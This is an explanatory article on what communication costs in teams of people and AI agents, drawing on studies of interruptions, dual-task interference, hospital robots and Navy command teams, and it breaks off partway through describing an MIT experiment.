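# The cost of communication in teamwork: how often people and AI agents should speak

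## What a message gives a team and what it takes

The cost of communication in teamwork is the time and effort a message takes from the speaker and the listener, plus the harm it does to work in progress. Teams accept this because messages carry facts to the people who need them and let a group agree on who will do what. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied this trade-off, partly to understand how human teams work and partly to decide when a machine should speak to the people or other machines it works with. These fields use the word *agent* for anything that perceives a situation and acts in it, such as a nurse, a robot or a computer program.

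For example, a nurse on a hospital ward is looking after patients in two neighbouring rooms, A and B. The patient in room A will need a fresh dressing, and the patient in room B a new infusion bag. A robot fetches supplies from a cupboard at the far end of the corridor and can carry one item per trip. The nurse is counting out tablets at a trolley between the two doors and will go into one of the rooms in a minute or two, but the robot has no information about which. If the robot asks, the nurse has to stop counting to answer. If it guesses wrong, it has to go back to the cupboard while the nurse waits at the bedside. If it waits until the nurse enters a room, it disturbs nobody but delivers the item late.

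The case is adapted from *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), in which a physician sets off down a corridor and a robot reaches the medicine cabinet still unable to tell which of two patients the medicine is for. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Mirsky, Macke and colleagues, 2020) had already posed the general problem of an agent that must help a teammate it has never planned with, though the two share a language.

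The fetching robot and the busy nurse are both realistic. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), Diligent Robotics has put its robot, Moxi, into more than 25 American hospitals, one of which has counted over 40,000 deliveries. The roboticist Laurel Riek and co-authors put the rate of interruptions in emergency departments as high as one every six minutes.

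### What a message can give

If the robot asks "Room A or room B?", the value of the answer depends on what the robot would have done without it. If the nurse always starts with room A and the robot has a record of this, the answer changes nothing and the question wastes everyone's time. *Investigating How to Make Robots Better Team Members* (Schiff, 2020) reports how Reuth Mirsky, first author of *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, identifies the cases where asking matters. A robot that checks the inventory at the same hour every day has no reason to ask about it. Asking is useful in what Mirsky calls "the window in the middle", where the situation is unclear and a robot that does not ask may do the wrong thing. One can calculate the value of the answer from how likely each room is and how much time each mistake wastes.

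A message can also pass on a fact. If the robot opens the cupboard and finds no infusion bags, the nurse has no reason to suspect this and will not ask, so the nurse will find out only if the robot volunteers it. Someone who volunteers a fact has to estimate what a teammate doesn't know, whereas someone who asks a question already knows roughly what information they need.

The remaining benefit is settling who does what. Two nurses who both know that room B needs an infusion may both walk to the cupboard to get one. They know enough about the patient but haven't agreed who will go, and saying "I'll take B" settles it. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) studies a physical version, in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room and can turn it either way, provided they turn it together. The robot can push in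 the direction it favours, or it can speak, giving either a command ("Let's rotate the table clockwise") or a reason ("I think I know the best way of doing the task"). One sentence often brings several benefits. By saying "Shall I get the dressing for room A?", a robot asks for a fact, reveals that it is free, and proposes a division of labour.

### What a message takes

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the fullest list of the costs, naming eleven. The speaker bears the costs of working out what to say and producing it, and the listener bears those of receiving the message and understanding it. They share the other seven, which include the costs of getting someone's attention, making them wait and repairing a misunderstanding.

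For the robot at the cupboard, the main drawback of speaking is the time it takes. The robot may have to drive back within earshot, and it has to say the sentence and wait for the reply, fetching nothing in the meantime. Nikolaidis and colleagues build this into their planner, which has the robot either move the table or speak at each step.

How much a message burdens the listener depends heavily on cognitive load, which is how much of a person's limited attention and working memory is in use at a given moment. A nurse walking back from a break can answer a question with almost no effort, but when the same nurse is counting tablets and holding a number in mind, a question takes up some of the same working memory. A question also demands more than a statement because the listener has to put together an answer.

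Speaker and listener can shift work onto each other. A robot that calls out "Infusion?" makes little effort, but the nurse has to work out whether it is offering an infusion bag, reporting one missing or asking for one. A longer sentence takes more time to say and hear, but may take less effort overall because the nurse can answer it with a nod. Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to minimise the total work both parties do, from the start of an utterance until both accept that the listener has understood it. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. Models of robots can include something similar. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2021), which extends the fetching problem, gives each question a base cost for breaking the silence and a further cost for each possible destination it names.

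A message can also interrupt a task. The nurse understands the question and answers "room A" in one second, but loses count of the tablets. An interruption here means a message that makes its receiver turn away from a task before finishing it. Even a short, clear message can do a lot of harm this way, depending mainly on when it arrives. The same question would have done almost no harm a minute later, with the tablets counted and the tray put down. Psychologists have measured this harm in the laboratory and at work, and it varies a good deal with the task and the moment. *Help or Hindrance* (2025), a study of robots in teams that treat patients against the clock, was motivated by the concern that badly designed robot messages can distract a team or lead it into errors.

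A robot can interrupt people without using words. Delivery robots need people to load them, unload them and sometimes clean them. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) point out in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* that every robot mission is therefore also a request for help from the staff the robot should be relieving. If the robot sets out while everyone is busy, it either interrupts someone when it arrives or waits at a door until someone comes. Waiting spares the staff but delays the delivery, so a fair account of how often to communicate has to weigh interruptions against delays.

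### Why teammates with the same goal still have to choose

Even teammates who agree on the goal face these difficulties and cannot simply tell each other everything. The economic theory of teams explains why. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but who control different decisions and may base them on different information. The nurse and the robot fit this definition well enough. Both serve the patients, but the nurse knows which patient comes next and the robot does not, while the robot may be the only one that can see into the cupboard.

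Computer scientists call this condition partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the situation. Even two copies of the same program with the same goal face it when one is in the corridor and the other is in the store room, because neither can act on a fact that has reached only the other.

The economist Kenneth Arrow observes in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982) that if sending information cost nothing, an organisation would have no reason not to send all of it to one place and work out the best plan there. People divide up decisions because sending information is costly. Arrow credits Jacob Marschak with introducing team theory to include that cost explicitly in the analysis.

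Arrow's own example shows how well a team can do without communicating. Several managers each hold a stock of one resource. A joint product needs the resources in equal amounts, so the scarcest one limits how much the group can make, and anything contributed beyond that limit is wasted. Each resource also has a less valuable use elsewhere. If the managers could see all the stocks, each would contribute an amount equal to the smallest stock. But each sees only their own. Arrow proves that, when the stocks vary independently, the best they can do without communicating is for each to contribute everything they have up to a shared ceiling, which they can calculate beforehand from how large the stocks are likely to be.

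Sometimes the rule wastes resources, because one manager contributes up to the ceiling while another has almost nothing to add. Full information would prevent this, but Arrow writes that whether the managers should pay for it depends on how the gain compares with the cost. The managers could also choose how much to say, for example by sending only rough reports of their stocks. More accurate reports would lead to better decisions but would presumably cost more.

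A speaker who cares only about their own results can ignore the trouble a message causes the listener, but a teammate has to consider it, because the listener's lost time reduces the result both are working for. When the robot in the corridor decides whether to ask its question, it should give full weight to making the nurse lose count. This matters more with more listeners. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, a 1990s paper on teams of software agents, Milind Tambe warns that as teams grow, the burden of messages can seriously damage their performance.

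Teams reduce the burden by relying on common ground, which is what teammates know and know that they share, so nobody has to say it. Suppose the ward's custom is to do dressings before infusions. If the robot has this custom in its memory and the nurse knows that it does, neither needs to mention it. If the nurse doesn't know, the nurse may well call out "Dressing first!" anyway. Building common ground takes messages, but teammates need fewer afterwards. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest, for example, that partners who have talked a task through may do better to switch to a channel that takes less effort, such as feeling which way the other is moving the table. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues argue in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that a user and an AI assistant carrying out tasks for them also need common ground, about the user's goals and how the assistant will pursue them. They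 list the burden this puts on the user among the open problems. They use the term only for practical agreement, without suggesting that the assistant understands as a person does.

### Cheap talk

Economists' cheap talk model of communication includes none of these costs. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain that "cheap" means that talking does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Talk can still matter a great deal, because listeners act on what they hear. In the paper's first example, a firm wants to give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she will be happier in the job that suits her, she can tell the firm the truth, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says.

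Cheap talk theory therefore deals with whether a listener can trust a speaker who might gain from lying. In a team with a common goal this problem largely goes away, and on Farrell and Rabin's account cheap talk between such partners can convey everything. The team still has to worry about the resources that talking uses, which the theory sets aside. Mannem and colleagues state that no real communication is cheap talk. Some cases come close, such as two programs on one machine that exchange a few numbers, or colleagues who chat while they wait for a lift. But few teams at work are in that position for long, and the nurse with the tablets is not in it at all.

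### How often to speak, and what to say

A communication policy is a rule that determines, for each situation, whether to speak, when, to whom and what to say. It need not be written down. A robot that never asks questions is following a policy, and a poor one whenever mistakes do more harm than questions. For the ward, a sensible policy might be to ask if the nurse's hands are free and otherwise to wait and watch the doors. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot with a more explicit policy. It asks only if it expects to learn enough about the person's goal to justify the interruption, and it treats a question as less of a burden the longer it has been since the last one. Siwek and Świetlicka point out that the program that sends hospital robots on their errands is also a communication policy, since it determines how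 often the staff get a call and how busy they are when it comes.

The general question is how often an agent should speak and what it should say, given what messages take from the team. The two parts depend on each other. If an agent picks the one question that settles the matter, it can otherwise stay silent, though it will have to ask again if it phrases that question badly.

The evidence on this question is of several kinds. Researchers use experiments and observation to establish facts about people, such as what an interruption does to a nurse's memory or how much the members of a good flight crew talk. Claims that a robot finishes sooner under one policy than under another, or that a group of programs can work with fewer messages, concern particular machines on particular tasks, often in simulation, and newer machines can overturn them. Claims that a certain rule for speaking is the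 best possible are mathematical. They are certain given their assumptions, but they apply to a real ward only so far as someone has measured the costs that go into them. The case of the nurse and the robot needs more than one kind of evidence. Mannem and colleagues note that one can compute the benefit of a question from information theory, but that only studies with people can show how much the question distracts them.

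## What speaking, listening and being interrupted do to a person's task

When the robot asks "Room A or room B?", the nurse has to understand the question, turn away from the tablets, plan an answer, say it, and then find their place in the count again. Any of these steps can slow the work or lead to a mistake. Psychologists have studied them separately, usually by giving people a simple task, such as following a moving ball on a screen, and measuring how much worse they do it while talking or just after an interruption. They call the loss from doing two tasks at once a dual-task cost.

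### Planning, speaking and listening

Speakers have to decide what to say and choose their words before they start, and they keep planning while they talk. Almor (2008), in *Why Does Language Interfere with Vision-Based Tasks?*, tested whether this disrupts a visual task more than listening does. Forty-seven students watched a screen and indicated which of two shapes had appeared while they listened to recorded explanations of how to do things like build an igloo or set up a fish tank. Every so often the recording stopped with a question, which the student answered aloud. Students took 262 milliseconds longer to respond to the shapes when they were speaking or preparing to speak than when they were listening. This was a substantial delay, since average response times ran from about 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, depending on how cluttered the display was.

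Almor could not separate preparing from speaking in that experiment, because most responses that began while a student was preparing also overlapped with some speech. To separate them, Almor ran a second experiment, also with 47 students, using a task that a computer could measure every hundredth of a second. The students used a mouse to keep a cursor as close as possible to a moving ball. They did this best while listening, worse while speaking, and worst in the gap between hearing a question and starting to answer it. The differences were much smaller than in the first experiment. Averaged over all conditions, the cursor trailed about 5% further behind the ball while students were speaking than while they were listening, and about 9% further while they were preparing to answer.

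The result also holds in conversation that is more natural than recorded scripts. In *Interference between conversation and a concurrent visuomotor task* (2014), Boiteau and colleagues had people follow a moving target while they talked with a member of the research team or a close friend. In both cases, talking hurt their tracking more than listening did. Tracking got worse as a person began to speak and improved towards the end of their turn. It got worse again near the end of the other person's turn, presumably because the listener was already working out a reply. Lee, Cerisano and colleagues found the same difference in free two-way conversation in *Talking Is Harder Than Listening* (2017).

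Evidence is mixed on whether people do a task worse while listening to speech than in silence. Rann and Almor (2022), in *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance*, asked students to use a steering wheel to keep one marker lined up with another that moved from side to side across a simulated road. In some blocks the students heard people on headphones introduce themselves by name, job and employer, and only had to remember these details. In others they had to greet the speaker and repeat the details, and in the rest they heard nothing. When the marker moved fast, the 30 students in the analysis steered worse in both the listening and the replying blocks than in silence. When it moved slowly, neither listening nor replying made a detectable difference. Steering got worse as students prepared to speak and began speaking, then recovered while they talked.

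A more recent experiment found that listening did not impair performance. Suzuki, Suzuki and Uehara (2025), in *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior*, measured how quickly 30 people could move their eyes to a dot that appeared away from the centre of a screen. The participants did this while answering questions, such as what the capital of Italy is, on one day, while listening to a recording of a novel on another, and with no other task on a third.

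While participants in Suzuki and colleagues' study were talking, their gaze took 260 milliseconds to travel to the dot and another 1.2 seconds to settle on it, compared with 161 milliseconds and about 0.55 seconds in silence. They also started moving their eyes about 20 milliseconds later, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Listening to the novel made no reliable difference to any of these times. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have paid the novel much attention. That would fit with Rann and Almor's result, since their listeners had a reason to pay attention: they knew that a memory test was coming.

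Speech can also affect people who are trying to ignore it. In *Concurrent listening affects speech planning and fluency*, Dutch speakers named pictures while ignoring Dutch speech, Chinese speech or the babble of eight voices, and the timing of what they said depended on which they heard. Two teammates who talk to each other may therefore make it slightly harder for a third to talk to someone else.

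The exchange probably disrupts the nurse at the trolley most during the second or so spent working out the answer. An announcement avoids that disruption, provided the nurse does not have to remember it for long. Answering may also disrupt the nurse less than it did the people in these experiments, because the nurse already knows which room comes next, whereas someone who has to name the capital of Italy must search their memory.

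### One pool of attention or several

Talking makes it harder to follow a ball, even though one uses the voice and the other uses the eyes and a hand. Sjerps and Meyer (2015) note that most explanations of why people do worse when they combine tasks assume a limit on the mental resources they can divide between them. In the simplest version, all tasks draw on a single pool, so a demanding task leaves less for whatever else the person is doing. This explains why planning an answer interferes more than listening does, if planning needs more attention.

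The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed instead that people have several partly separate resources. Rann and Almor set out his model, which compares two tasks along four lines:

- whether they involve perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out a response
- whether information arrives through the eyes or the ears
- whether they use focused vision or the wider visual field
- whether they deal with spatial information or with words and other symbols

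The more two tasks have in common, the more they should interfere with each other. Reading directions from a screen should therefore harm driving more than listening to the same directions, because reading and driving both need the eyes.

Some experiments support the idea of separate resources. The Psychonomic Society's *When opposites slow you down but don't collide* describes one in which people combined a task they heard and answered aloud with a task they saw and answered by pressing a key. Doing both at once barely hurt their performance. Wickens's model can also explain why talking harms performance on a tracking task. Planning a sentence and deciding how to move both involve thinking and choosing a response, even though one uses words and the other positions. The two accounts are hard to tell apart on this point, since both predict that preparing to speak is the part of talking that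 interferes most.

The direction of a voice gives a better test, because it should not matter if all tasks draw on one general pool. Almor played the recordings from loudspeakers in front of the students, behind them or to either side. When the voice came from the front, where the students were already looking, preparing to answer did not hurt their tracking. When it came from anywhere else, the cursor trailed 11 to 13% further behind the ball during preparation than during listening. Almor suggests that people keep track of where their conversation partner is, and that this takes some of the same spatial attention as the visual task. The effect is small, though, and the shape-spotting experiment gave only weak signs of it.

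If there is a single pool, harder conversations should also harm performance more, but the evidence is divided. Kunar, Cole and colleagues (2018), in *It is not good to talk*, had people keep track of several moving objects on a screen while discussing either easy or difficult questions. Talking made them worse at the task by the same amount for both kinds of question. Suzuki and colleagues cite other work in which more complex conversations distracted drivers more.

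Rann and Almor also describe Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen's theory of threaded cognition, which treats doing two tasks at once as a scheduling problem. People have several resources, such as vision, memory and the control of movement, and each can serve only one task at a time. Two tasks interfere only when they need the same resource at the same time, so one has to wait. This fits the way talking interferes with another task more at some points in a sentence than at others, which is hard to explain with a model that only adds up the demands of the two tasks. It also suggests that the timing of a message can matter as much as its difficulty.

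### Passengers and callers

The harm that talking does to driving depends on whom the driver talks to, because a passenger, unlike a caller, can see the road. A passenger can stop talking at a busy junction or point out a car that is braking, while a caller who doesn't know the traffic has changed may keep asking questions. Passengers also share more common ground with the driver, which makes some things easier to say. In Almor's example, a driver admires a car in the next lane. The driver can tell a passenger "that's what I'd like to be driving", but on the phone has to explain which car it is and where.

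These are good reasons to expect passengers to be less distracting, but talking to someone who shares the driver's view of the road can still be a distraction. Suzuki and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that drivers reacted more slowly to what they saw when talking to a passenger, on a hand-held phone or on a hands-free phone. The delay on hands-free phones also suggests that holding the phone is not the main problem.

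The delay may not be equally long in all three cases, and reaction time is only one part of driving. A passenger might slow the driver's reactions a little and still make the journey safer by spotting hazards and going quiet when the road gets difficult. Whether talk harms a task seems to depend partly on how much the speaker knows about what the listener is doing. Like the passenger, a robot that can see that the nurse is counting has some of this knowledge.

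### Turning away and coming back

In the experiments described so far, people tried to do two things at once. An interruption makes them stop one task to do another, and it can harm their performance after it ends. Researchers measure this harm by the number of mistakes people make when they return to the original task and by resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the first action back on that task.

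In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) studied how short an interruption could be and still cause mistakes. They taught 300 students a procedure with seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple decision about a display of letters and numbers. At U, for example, the student decided whether a character was underlined or in italics. After L, the student started again at U. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so the students had to remember where they were.

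Students followed a procedure, and about once every six steps a box appeared into which they had to copy a few characters. Copying four characters took 4.4 seconds on average. On the step right after an interruption, students did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When they had only two letters to copy, the interruption lasted 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the procedure, and the error rate still rose from 2.0% to 4.3%.

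When the students lost their place after an interruption, they tended to repeat the step they had just done, whereas at other times they were more likely to skip one. For someone giving out medicines, repeating a step could mean giving the same dose twice. When the students did the right step, they were no more likely than usual to give the wrong answer, and from the second step after the interruption onwards they made no more mistakes than before.

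Altmann and colleagues suggest that thinking about one step normally brings the next one to mind, and that even a brief shift of attention breaks this chain. They doubt that the students forgot their place as time passed, because copying two letters took no longer than an ordinary step.

People may not notice that this has happened. After the 4.4-second interruptions the students took only 0.3 seconds longer than usual over their next step, and after the 2.8-second ones they were no slower at all. Measuring only this delay, the resumption lag, would have missed most of the harm. Altmann and colleagues point out that in earlier studies people were usually slower to resume but no less accurate. In many of those studies the screen showed more information about the task, so people may have used the extra time to work out where they had got to. If so, a nurse who has to answer questions while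 counting tablets would do better to move each counted tablet to a separate tray than to keep the number in mind.

The timing of an interruption matters too. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) asked 12 people to edit short videos, plan routes and correct documents on a computer. At chosen points between subtasks, they interrupted people with a window that presented an unrelated decision about whether to buy or sell shares, which took about 20 seconds. Three features of the task helped predict how long people took to resume. People resumed faster when the interruption came between two major parts of a task rather than between two small steps. They also resumed faster when they had less to remember across the gap, so a point where they had to carry a seven-digit number from one step to the next was a bad time to interrupt.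 Finally, they resumed faster when the next subtask was easy.

Iqbal and Bailey tested these predictions on 12 other people doing two new tasks, making a collage and designing a form. Typical resumption lags were 0.5 seconds at the points they had rated least disruptive, 1.0 seconds at medium points and 1.7 seconds at the most disruptive. The predictions were rough, classifying 53% of interruptions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. In the first experiment, the three features explained about a quarter of the variation in lag. Every interruption in the study came at a boundary between subtasks, but Iqbal and Bailey cite earlier studies in which people interrupted at random moments took up to 30% longer to resume, and made up to twice as many errors, as people interrupted at boundaries. Findings like these underlie software that predicts when a person is interruptible.

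People also change how they work when they expect interruptions. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people worked faster when someone kept interrupting them. The 48 participants were mostly German university students in a laboratory, playing a human resources manager just back from holiday. They had to answer twelve emails in each of three sessions. In one session nobody disturbed them. In the other two, a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes by phone or instant message, with questions about human resources in one session and unrelated questions in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

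The students spent 22.8 minutes on the emails without interruptions, and 20.3 or 20.6 minutes with them. Their speed didn't depend on whether the interrupting questions were on the same topic as the emails. When interrupted, they wrote slightly shorter messages, but made no more mistakes and were no less polite. They also reported more frustration and effort, and rated their stress at 9.5 and 9.1 on a 20-point scale, against 6.9 in the quiet session.

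These times exclude the minutes the students spent dealing with the supervisor. The supervisor would have asked about ten questions in twenty minutes, so if each took more than about 14 seconds to answer, the students finished later overall even though they wrote their emails faster. Mark and colleagues think the students sped up to make up for the time they knew they would lose. Each session lasted only about 20 minutes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone could keep up that pace for a working day. By contrast, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper, reports that interruptions made people slower but had no effect on stress or time pressure. Whether interruptions slow people down or stress them may depend on how much the task allows them to speed up.

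### A robot that asks in the middle of a task

Mannem and colleagues built a physical version of the fetching problem to measure how much answering a robot's question interferes with a person's task. Thirty people aged 18 to 22 each worked in a room marked out as a grid eight metres square. Before each trial, the participant had 30 seconds to memorise ten words, such as the names of cities or vegetables. The participant then walked to one of four stations and wrote down as many of the words as possible. Each station was named by a sequence of three shapes and needed a pen of a particular colour, which the robot fetched. While the participant was walking, the robot asked where they were going. A hidden operator controlled the robot, though the participants believed it was acting by itself.

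Each participant did one trial without a question and then 15 trials with one, in random order. Mannem and colleagues varied the distance from which the robot asked (1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres), whether it asked at the start or in the middle of the walk, and which of three questions it asked. The robot asked whether the person was going to a particular station, naming all three shapes; whether the station had a particular shape in it; or "What station are you going to?" After each trial the participants rated the robot on five-point scales.

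The participants remembered about seven and a half of the ten words whether or not the robot had asked them a question. The ratings were less favourable to the robot. The table shows how they differed from the trial without a question.

| What varied | Words remembered | How helpful the robot seemed | How distracting the robot seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | No change, but slightly more wrong words at 5 m | Less helpful at every distance | More distracting at 5 m only |
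| Timing | No change | Less helpful at both times | No reliable change |
| Question | No change | Less helpful with all three questions | More distracting with the open question only |

None of the three factors changed how comfortable people felt working with the robot, and the differences in the other ratings were often less than one point. Mannem and colleagues had expected the open question to be the most demanding, because the person has to recall and say a sequence of shapes while holding ten words in mind. The experiments on planning and speaking are consistent with that expectation. A yes-or-no question takes the robot longer to say, but it leaves the person almost nothing to plan.

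Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask its question while it is nearby, even if it might not need the answer, rather than risk having to ask from further away later. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they compared each distance only with the trial without a question, not with the other distances. A reliable difference at 5 metres and none at 3 does not show that 5 metres is worse than 3. The robot also guessed worse at long range, where the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was no at 4.2 and 5 metres, but usually yes at 1.2 metres, so people may have been reacting partly to the wrong guesses. The effect of timing is also hard to separate from that of distance, because the robot asked at the start of the walk only from 1.2 metres.

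The comparison with the no-question trial has two weaknesses. That trial always came first, when participants may have been more alert, as Mannem and colleagues acknowledge. The operator also had the robot fetch the right pen every time, whatever the person answered. Participants saw a robot bring the right pen without asking, and then one that asked and did no better, so it is not surprising that they found the second less helpful. They might have rated it higher if its question had saved them from getting the wrong pen.

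The finding that questions did not harm memory also calls for caution. A metronome set everyone's walking pace at one square every five seconds, so questions could not slow anyone down, and only the memory test could reveal any harm to performance. Mannem and colleagues say that the test may have been too hard or too easy to reveal a difference. It also differed from the test in which Altmann and colleagues found errors. Someone remembering a list of cities can resume from any point, but someone partway through a procedure has to know which step comes next. Counting tablets is more like following a procedure. The study shows that a five-second exchange can annoy people without measurably harming their memory, but it gives a hospital little reason to think that a robot can safely question a nurse who is counting.

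### Speech and lights on a crash cart

People under time pressure have less attention to spare, and how busy they are may affect their performance more than how a robot talks to them. In Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues' *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (2022), a US Army study, 32 people worked with a robot on a simulated search of a building. The number of demands on them affected their performance more than whether the robot's messages were directive.

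*Help or Hindrance* looked at whether a robot should speak or use lights. The robot was a crash cart, the trolley of drawers that holds drugs and equipment for reviving a patient. Eighty-four people, 39 of them with some clinical background, worked in groups of three or four on a dummy patient in a room with a beeping heart monitor. They ran through a resuscitation procedure three times, for five minutes each time. A researcher standing behind the cart controlled it to help the groups find supplies in the drawers and remember to give a drug at regular intervals.

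In one run the cart announced where supplies were and blinked all its lights as a reminder to give the drug. In another it blinked the lights on the correct drawer and spoke the reminders. In the remaining run it gave no help. The teams rated their workload lowest, and the cart most useful and easiest to use, when it spoke the locations and used lights for the reminders. They preferred lights for locations and spoken reminders to no help.

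Wickens's model offers one reason for this. A person rummaging for equipment is already using their eyes, and can hear "Drawer 1" without looking up. A spoken reminder to the whole team interrupts their conversation in a way that a light does not. But someone has to be facing the cart to see the light, and the researchers warn that a team could easily miss it. The design also changed how both jobs were done at once, so it cannot show whether the better rating came from the spoken locations, the silent reminders or the combination.

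A pilot study with 19 people led the researchers to shorten the cart's spoken prompts. At first the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and people often started going through the drawers before it finished. For the main study, the researchers cut this to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers so that nobody had to count them. They also dropped plain alert sounds for these two jobs because people could not tell what the sounds meant.

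The main study measured only what people thought of the cart, not whether the teams found supplies faster or gave the drug on time. In the pen experiment, people's opinion of the robot fell while their memory stayed the same, so a team's ratings are a poor guide to whether a message helped or harmed its work.

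## How much successful human teams talk

Speaking disrupts a person's own work, and listening sometimes does too, so the best teams might be the ones that talk least. Much of the research on this question came from the US Navy. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, recounts that the ship's anti-air warfare officer had passed on reports that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. The officer had not confirmed the reports, and a glance at the nearest console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Incidents like this led the Navy to fund experiments on how command teams share information under stress.

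### Offering information before anyone asks

Communication overhead, an idea that MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty set out in 2004, is the total time and mental effort a team spends exchanging information. Two teams can share the same facts with very different overhead. Suppose an officer needs to know how fast an aircraft is flying. The officer can ask the radar operator, who has to stop other work to answer. But if the operator has already reported the speed, the team has sent one message instead of two, and nobody has had to plan a question.

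Entin and Serfaty called the first way explicit coordination and the second implicit coordination, which means anticipating what teammates need so that they don't have to ask. They concluded from experiments with naval teams that teams do better under time pressure if members offer information before anyone requests it. Other researchers use "implicit coordination" more narrowly, for teamwork that needs no overt communication at all. By Entin and Serfaty's definition, a team can coordinate implicitly and still talk a great deal.

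To offer the right fact at the right time, people need a good working picture of what their teammates are doing, which psychologists call a mental model. Sperry distinguishes a shared model of the situation, which lets everyone foresee roughly what will happen next, from a model of the other members' jobs, which lets each person foresee what the others will need. Both are forms of common ground. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of how teams organise their knowledge. Teams whose members had compatible knowledge, or knew who on the team knew what, tended to perform better, even after the analysis controlled for how well the members worked together and how motivated they were.

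One of the Navy's experiments tested whether teams can learn to anticipate. The research company Alphatech put 59 military officers and one civilian into 12 teams of five, and each team ran a simulated control room on a warship in the Arabian Gulf. Four members watched screens and reported to the fifth, the officer in charge, who decided which aircraft and ships were threats. Each team played two scenarios of about half an hour, received its training, then played two more. One scenario in each pair was calm and the other was crowded with radar contacts. Four teams got no extra training, four learned to recognise stress and adapt how they coordinated, and four learned this and also heard regular summaries from the officer in charge.

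Green (1994) explains in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* that once the officer has summarized the situation, the others need to speak only when they know something that doesn't fit. One message to everyone can therefore save several questions. Green concluded that the training worked, but it taught several skills at once, including how to help an overloaded teammate, so the improvement may not have come from asking fewer questions.

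### The anticipation ratio

Researchers measure implicit coordination with the anticipation ratio, which divides the information people send by the information they request. If a team sends 90 items of information and makes 30 requests, the ratio is 3. A high ratio suggests that people mostly get what they need before they have to ask.

Papers define the ratio differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Sperry also divides the items sent by the total of items and requests, which gives 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75 for the same team. Other papers divide all messages by requests, which gives 120 ÷ 30 = 4 if the team sent nothing else. Researchers often read a value above 1 as a sign of anticipation, but this last version can never fall below 1, because every request is also a message.

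The ratio also doesn't measure how much a team talks. A team that sends 9 items and makes 3 requests also scores 3, with a tenth of the messages. If the people who classify the messages count answers as information sent, a team whose members share information only when asked will score about 1 without anticipating anything.

Sperry used data from the Alphatech experiment to compare the four teams that expert observers rated highest with the three they rated lowest. Two psychologists had classified each message as a request, a transfer (something a person passed on without being asked) or an acknowledgment such as "roger". The table gives messages per minute in the scenarios after training.

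| | Four best teams | Three weakest teams |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 7.67 | 6.25 |
| Transfers | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| Acknowledgments | 2.10 | 1.28 |
| Requests by the officer in charge | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Requests by the other four members | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Anticipation ratio | 1.97 | 1.65 |

The best teams talked more than the weakest. The psychologist Nancy Cooke gave a different account on the podcast Mindworks, saying that members of good teams knew one another's roles, spoke only about the important parts of a situation and "didn't talk as much as poor teams". She linked this to Entin and Serfaty's work. Sperry's figures support part of her account, since in the best teams the officer volunteered more and the four members under the officer asked fewer questions. But the difference in the overall anticipation ratio could easily be due to chance (p = .099, meaning that a gap at least this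 large would turn up about one time in ten if the two groups did not really differ).

The officers in charge of the best teams also asked more questions. Officers in both groups volunteered about 0.49 items of information a minute, but those in the best teams made 0.51 requests for it and those in the weakest only 0.23. The best officers therefore had a lower anticipation ratio for information, 0.84 compared with 2.36 for the weakest. Sperry suggests that the best officers had a better idea of what they needed to know. If so, a high ratio can sometimes mean that the leader is asking too little.

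The effect of pressure did not match the theory either. Across both groups of teams, members made 48% more requests per minute in the crowded scenarios than in the calm ones, but only 30% more transfers. In the calm scenarios the anticipation ratio rose from 1.67 in the opening period to 2.29 in the last, while in the crowded ones it fell from 2.09 to 1.45. More radar contacts gave people more to ask about, and evidently most of them did not get the answers in advance. When new problems began to arrive in the middle period, the best teams had no better an anticipation ratio than the weakest, at 1.73 against 1.91.

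None of these figures is strong evidence, because Sperry compared only seven teams on more than 50 measures of communication. With that many measures, one would expect two or three "significant" differences by chance alone. Sperry also ignored which training each team had received, so the best teams may have talked differently because of their training.

### Saying what comes next

The ratio treats all volunteered information alike, though some of it is much more useful than the rest. An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2016, was designed to separate the two kinds. Thirteen teams of four people searched nine rooms in a computer game for coloured blocks and carried them to a drop-off point. Each player could see only the room they were in, and not where the others were. Boards separated the players, who had to keep silent and choose their messages from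 a menu.

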